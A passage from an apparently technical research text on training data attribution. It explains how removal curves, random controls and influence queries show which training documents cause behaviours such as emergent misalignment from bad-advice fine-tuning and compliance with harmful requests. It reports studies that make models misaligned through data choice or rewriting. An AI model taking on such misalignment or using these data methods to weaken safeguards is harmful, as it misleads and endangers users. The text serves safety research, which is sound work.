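The researcher deletes the top 1%, 5%, 10% and so on of the ranked documents, retrains the model with several random seeds after each deletion, and plots how often it shows the behaviour. Each deletion needs two controls of the same size. One deletes random documents, to measure how much of the change comes from having less data. The other deletes the lowest-ranked documents, to test whether the bottom of the ranking is informative too.

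Suppose a model trained on 10,000 documents shows a behaviour in 40% of its responses, and would never show it without those documents. The table gives the rate after each deletion, assuming the documents' effects are additive in every row but the last. In the last row, any one of the copies is enough to teach the behaviour.

| Cause and ranking | Top 1% deleted | Top 10% deleted | Random 10% deleted | Bottom 10% deleted |
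|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal documents, ranked correctly | 0% | 0% | 36% | 40% |
| 10,000 documents of graded influence, ranked correctly | 39.2% | 32.4% | 36% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 equal documents | 39.6% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 100 equal documents, ranked at random | 39.6% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 100 interchangeable copies, ranked at random | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the graded case, influence falls linearly from twice the average to zero. A perfectly diffuse cause and a concentrated cause with a useless ranking produce identical curves. The redundant copies produce an even flatter curve, although deleting all 100 together would end the behaviour.

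If deleting 40 documents removes a behaviour, the smallest set that would do so has at most 40 members, however poor the ranking was. Ilyas and colleagues used their retraining results as upper bounds on the number of photographs a prediction depended on. A failed deletion is much harder to interpret, because a better ranking might still have found a small set.

The random control should resemble the documents that the method selects. For image classifiers, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* deletes the top images for a test image, retrains with three seeds and records whether the new models misclassify it on average. Its random control deletes images of the same class as the test image. A control drawn from all classes would make a method look better than it is if the method only picked the right class. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data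 Attribution* restricts every method's choices to the same class. For a language model, the control could be random documents in the same format as the top-ranked ones.

The effect of deleting the top-ranked documents can differ reliably from that of random deletion and the difference can still be small. In experiments on image generators, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports separately how reliably a deletion differs from random deletion and how much it changes the generated images. The size of the change matters more for judging diffuseness, because with enough seeds the two deletions will differ reliably even if influence is only slightly unequal.

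### Why a flat curve is ambiguous

Rosser and Lee plotted a removal curve for one broad habit, presenting both sides of an argument. They deleted more and more of the documents that a language-model judge ranked highest. The habit declined, but no faster than it did under random deletion. As in the table, either a diffuse cause or a bad ranking could explain this.

The retraining results from their control experiment with risky financial advice show how little a mediocre ranking can achieve, even when the cause is known:

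| Method of choosing documents | Share of bad documents deleted | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

With 800 responses per condition, the gap between EK-FAC and random deletion is about one standard error. A researcher who had only EK-FAC would have seen almost no difference and might have concluded that the cause was diffuse. The activation method deleted slightly fewer bad documents than EK-FAC but left half as much misbehaviour, so unless seed variation explains the difference, the bad documents it deleted were more harmful.

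Rosser and Lee avoided this ambiguity with an intervention that needs no ranking, stripping every bold marker from the training data. The retrained model still used bold in as many responses as before, which fits their suspicion that the habit existed before fine-tuning. They also repeated two removal experiments on an earlier version of the model, from before a training stage that included many assistant-style examples. Filtering worked somewhat better on that version, especially for the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. A removal curve therefore shows only the effect of deleting data from the training stage being filtered.

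Refusal was the behaviour that filtering could remove, and the researchers also tested whether adding documents would restore it. Training on coding problems alone did not make the model refuse more, but adding the quarter of the full dataset that ranked highest for refusal brought the behaviour back. The deleted documents had therefore contributed to refusal, and similar documents were enough to teach it.

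Deleting documents may also have too little effect to show whether a ranking is useful. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four language models by its influence on abstention, or declining to answer unanswerable questions. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and deleted it, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses. Deleting the data or doubling its weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the same examples to encourage or discourage abstention changed the models' behaviour much more, and usually more than rewriting random examples did.

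They found a similar contrast for refusing harmful requests. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 when trained on the original data. Deleting the examples that supposedly helped most lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples so that they complied with harmful requests lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. But on another benchmark, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones.

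Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can have much more leverage than deleting them reveals. But rewriting a response trains the model on something new, so the effect shows where new training would change the behaviour most. The original responses to those prompts may have contributed very little. Rewriting can therefore show that a ranking contains information about a behaviour, but not that the behaviour had a concentrated origin.

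### Graded influence in the bad-advice data

The removal experiments of Paulo and colleagues are more informative, because some of their curves are not flat. Their three datasets, on cars, careers and education, each had 5,900 examples of bad advice. Training on these examples leads to broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. For each deletion, they trained OLMo 3 7B 12 times, combining four initialisations with three data orders. Each model answered 44 questions ten times, and another language model judged which answers were misaligned.

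Training on the full set of career advice produced misaligned answers about 45% of the time, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning. The researchers then deleted a fifth of the examples in different ways:

| Examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
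| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The number of runs matters when the difference is only 5 percentage points. Each model gives 440 answers, so with one run per condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points from sampling the answers alone. With 12 runs, it is about 1 point. Variation between seeds adds to both figures.

If these researchers had used only WildGuard, the classifier for harmful text, they would have found an almost flat curve and might have concluded that all the examples mattered equally. The influence scores revealed an ordering in the same data that WildGuard did not detect. EK-FAC and gradient cosines agreed closely in this study, but both methods used the same behavioural query, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

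These figures can't give a reliable top-share because the examples' effects don't add up. Deleting a random fifth of the examples changed little, and deleting the top fifth removed only 5 points of the increase. If the effects were additive, random deletion would have removed about a fifth of the increase, or 8 points, and deleting the top fifth would have removed more. The remaining examples must have made up for most of the loss.

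To a better approximation, the misalignment rate depends on the average influence of the examples and hardly at all on their number. This can be checked roughly against the earlier results for separate tenths of the ranking, which ranged from about 20 points above the rate for a random tenth to about 20 below. If the rates fell in equal steps, the top fifth would average 18 points above the random rate. Deleting it would lower the overall average by 4.4 points, and deleting the bottom fifth would raise it by the same amount. The observed fall was 5 points, close to the prediction, but the observed rise was about twice the predicted one.

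Training on small selections supports the same conclusion. A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the whole dataset. The rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on how the researchers chose the 5%. Since a random 5% was enough, many different small subsets of the data can teach the behaviour, and none of them is indispensable.

A single pass through 1% of the data caused little misalignment, but that was only 59 examples, or four training steps at the batch size of 16, so training ended before the learning rate finished its planned ten-step rise. When the researchers repeated the selected examples to match the usual number of steps, the top 1% recovered most of the misalignment, and the bottom 1% barely raised it. A few dozen examples can therefore be enough to cause most of the misalignment without being necessary for it.

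Training on larger portions of the low-scoring examples still made the model misaligned, but deleting them from the full dataset, which left only the stronger examples, made the model more misaligned. One low-scoring answer recommended a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, while a high-scoring one suggested claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Both are bad advice, but the first is much milder. Ratings of how wrong or overconfident the advice was correlated only moderately with influence.

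The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. For the car advice, most correlations between different models were only 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two datasets some were negative. The variation between seeds is too small to explain this. Filtering OLMo's training data with other models' scores usually produced a smaller gap between deleting the most and least influential examples than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Averaging scores over several models would therefore make influence look more diffuse than it is for any one of them.

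Influence in this dataset is diffuse but unequal. It varies gradually between examples, and the examples can largely replace one another. But every example was bad advice, so the experiment could not show how concentrated influence would be in a dataset where most documents are unrelated to the behaviour. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two kinds almost perfectly and EK-FAC did so less well, yet deleting 20% of the data by EK-FAC score reduced misalignment slightly more than deleting the same amount by WildGuard score. Deleting 20% was too little to remove all the bad advice, so the result depended on which bad examples were removed. Rosser and Lee deleted half the data in their test, which was enough for an accurate classifier to remove nearly every bad document.

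### How the query can favour general features

A removal curve also depends on the query. Documents that share a response's topic or wording can raise its log-probability without teaching the trait, as with the malicious answer about revenge.

Suppose the gradient of a malicious answer has a component of 1 in a direction for malice and 3 in a direction for the answer's topic. Of 1,000,000 training documents, 100 have a gradient of 1 in the malice direction, 10,000 have a gradient of 1 in the topic direction, and the rest have neither. The dot product gives each malicious document a score of 1 and each topical document a score of 3, so the malicious documents receive 0.3% of the attribution mass. Deleting the top 1% removes all the topical documents and none of the malicious ones. The removal curve is therefore flat here too, even though the scores are accurate for the query, because the query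 gradient includes the topic as well as malice.

Averaging over many answers improves the ranking but not the top-share. If the researcher averages over 44 malicious answers on different topics, each with its own 10,000 topical documents, a topical document scores only 3/44, or 0.07. The 100 malicious documents rise to the top, and deleting them would remove the trait. But the 440,000 topical documents have a combined score of 30,000, so the malicious documents still account for only 0.3% of the total.

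A researcher can remove the topic from both measures by scoring the documents for a malicious answer and for a harmless answer to the same question, then subtracting one set of scores from the other. The 100 documents then hold all the remaining influence. Paulo and colleagues built such a contrast into their query by weighting ten answers to each question according to how far their alignment scores were from the question's average. Their results hardly changed when they used only half of the questions to compute the scores. *Under the Influence* uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammar being tested, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself".

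The alternative query of Kowal and colleagues, a direction in the model's activations, avoids the answer's wording in another way. If the vector v represents a trait in one layer, the query is v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's activation on a prompt x, and the score becomes

score(z) = g_v · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here g_v is the gradient of v · a(x), and the other symbols are as before. They call this method Concept Influence. In tests on four half-bad datasets, filtering by these scores changed malicious behaviour more than filtering by ordinary influence functions did. On three of the datasets, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. The documents, model and type of Hessian approximation were the same, so changing the query was enough to rearrange much of the ranking.

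The absolute scores are harder to compare. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by theme, the highest theme score under Concept Influence was nearly 2,000 times the highest under influence functions. This ratio is not evidence of concentration, because Concept Influence measures a change in an activation and influence functions measure a change in log-probability. Concept Influence also depends on the chosen direction. If that direction represents dramatic language as well as malice, documents with dramatic language will score highly even if they aren't malicious.

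General features can dominate even when the researcher has a clear target. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) selected worked solutions for training a model on particular mathematics benchmarks. Fifty directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation in the solutions' gradients, and these directions were largely the same across targets. In 56% of cases, the researchers could use rankings based only on these directions to identify which of five targets a set of reference problems came from. After they removed the average gradient and those 50 directions, the figure rose to 71%.

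Removing the shared directions also improved training. Models trained on 10,000 solutions chosen this way averaged 60.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for an earlier gradient method, LESS, and 55.0% for random selection. Choosing the longest solutions, without reference to the target, gave 58.7%. A method can therefore beat random selection through a general property such as length, and the same could happen in a removal test. A researcher can check for this by computing rankings for several unrelated behaviours and deleting the top documents for each. If all the deletions weaken the behaviour being studied equally, the ranking has probably found generally important documents.

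### Documents that match a trait without teaching it

A researcher can also train on the top-ranked documents, rather than delete them, and see whether they teach the trait. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this for web documents in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Artificially strengthening some of these features could make a well-behaved model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a feature that normally responded to attempts to make a model drop its safeguards produced misaligned answers 62% of the time.

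The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. For each feature, the average activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the first 1,000 documents and the first 30,000. Activation therefore looks fairly concentrated, but it measures how closely a document resembles a feature, not the effect of removing that document from training.

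In 21 of 23 cases, fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made the feature more active. But when the researchers paired documents with suitable prompts and cleaned up their formatting, training on them did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. Random web documents gave similar results.

The effect was stronger when the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and responses inspired by the same documents. Training on these made up to 10.8% of Gemma 2 9B's answers misaligned, with 5% incoherence. Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when trained at the same learning rate on model-written pairs inspired by random documents. The content of the selected documents therefore mattered, but only when a model had rewritten it as answers to prompts.

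It is unclear whether the format or the model's phrasing made the difference. The failure of the original documents also does not show that such text is unimportant in pretraining, where models read it as plain text rather than as an assistant's answers. The million documents were also a stand-in for the models' real pretraining data, which is not public. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during an earlier stage of training, which was beyond their budget.

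### Dataset size and pretraining scale

Deleting documents changes the amount of training as well as its content. Paulo and colleagues checked whether this mattered by repeating some of the remaining examples until every model had the same number of training steps, and the results hardly changed. Deleting random documents is another control, but two sets with the same number of documents can contain very different amounts of text. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, selections of 10,000 solutions contained between 35 million and 142 million tokens, depending on the method. If the top-ranked documents are unusually long, the randomly deleted documents should have the same total length.

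A large deletion can also weaken a behaviour by damaging training in general. In one of Rosser and Lee's experiments, filtering appeared to remove the habit of citing ethical theories. But the retrained model's other habits also resembled those of the model before fine-tuning, so it had apparently learned nothing from the data. Measuring several unrelated behaviours after each deletion would reveal this failure.

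Scale is a bigger obstacle, because the top 1% of 5,900 examples is 59 examples, but the top 1% of a billion pretraining documents is 10 million. If deleting those 10 million removed a behaviour, its cause could still be anything from a single page to millions of pages. A removal curve for pretraining data would need much smaller steps, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents, and each step would require several full training runs. *Under the Influence* retrained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, but they were small GPT-2-type models.

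Large models are also trained on more data, which is more likely to contain substitutes for whatever a researcher deletes. In a fine-tuning experiment by Kowal and colleagues, training on all the English conversations in a dataset raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Training on only 5% of them, selected for safety, gave the same score. If the pretraining data for a behaviour is equally redundant, a removal curve could stay flat until almost all the relevant data is gone, even with a perfect ranking.
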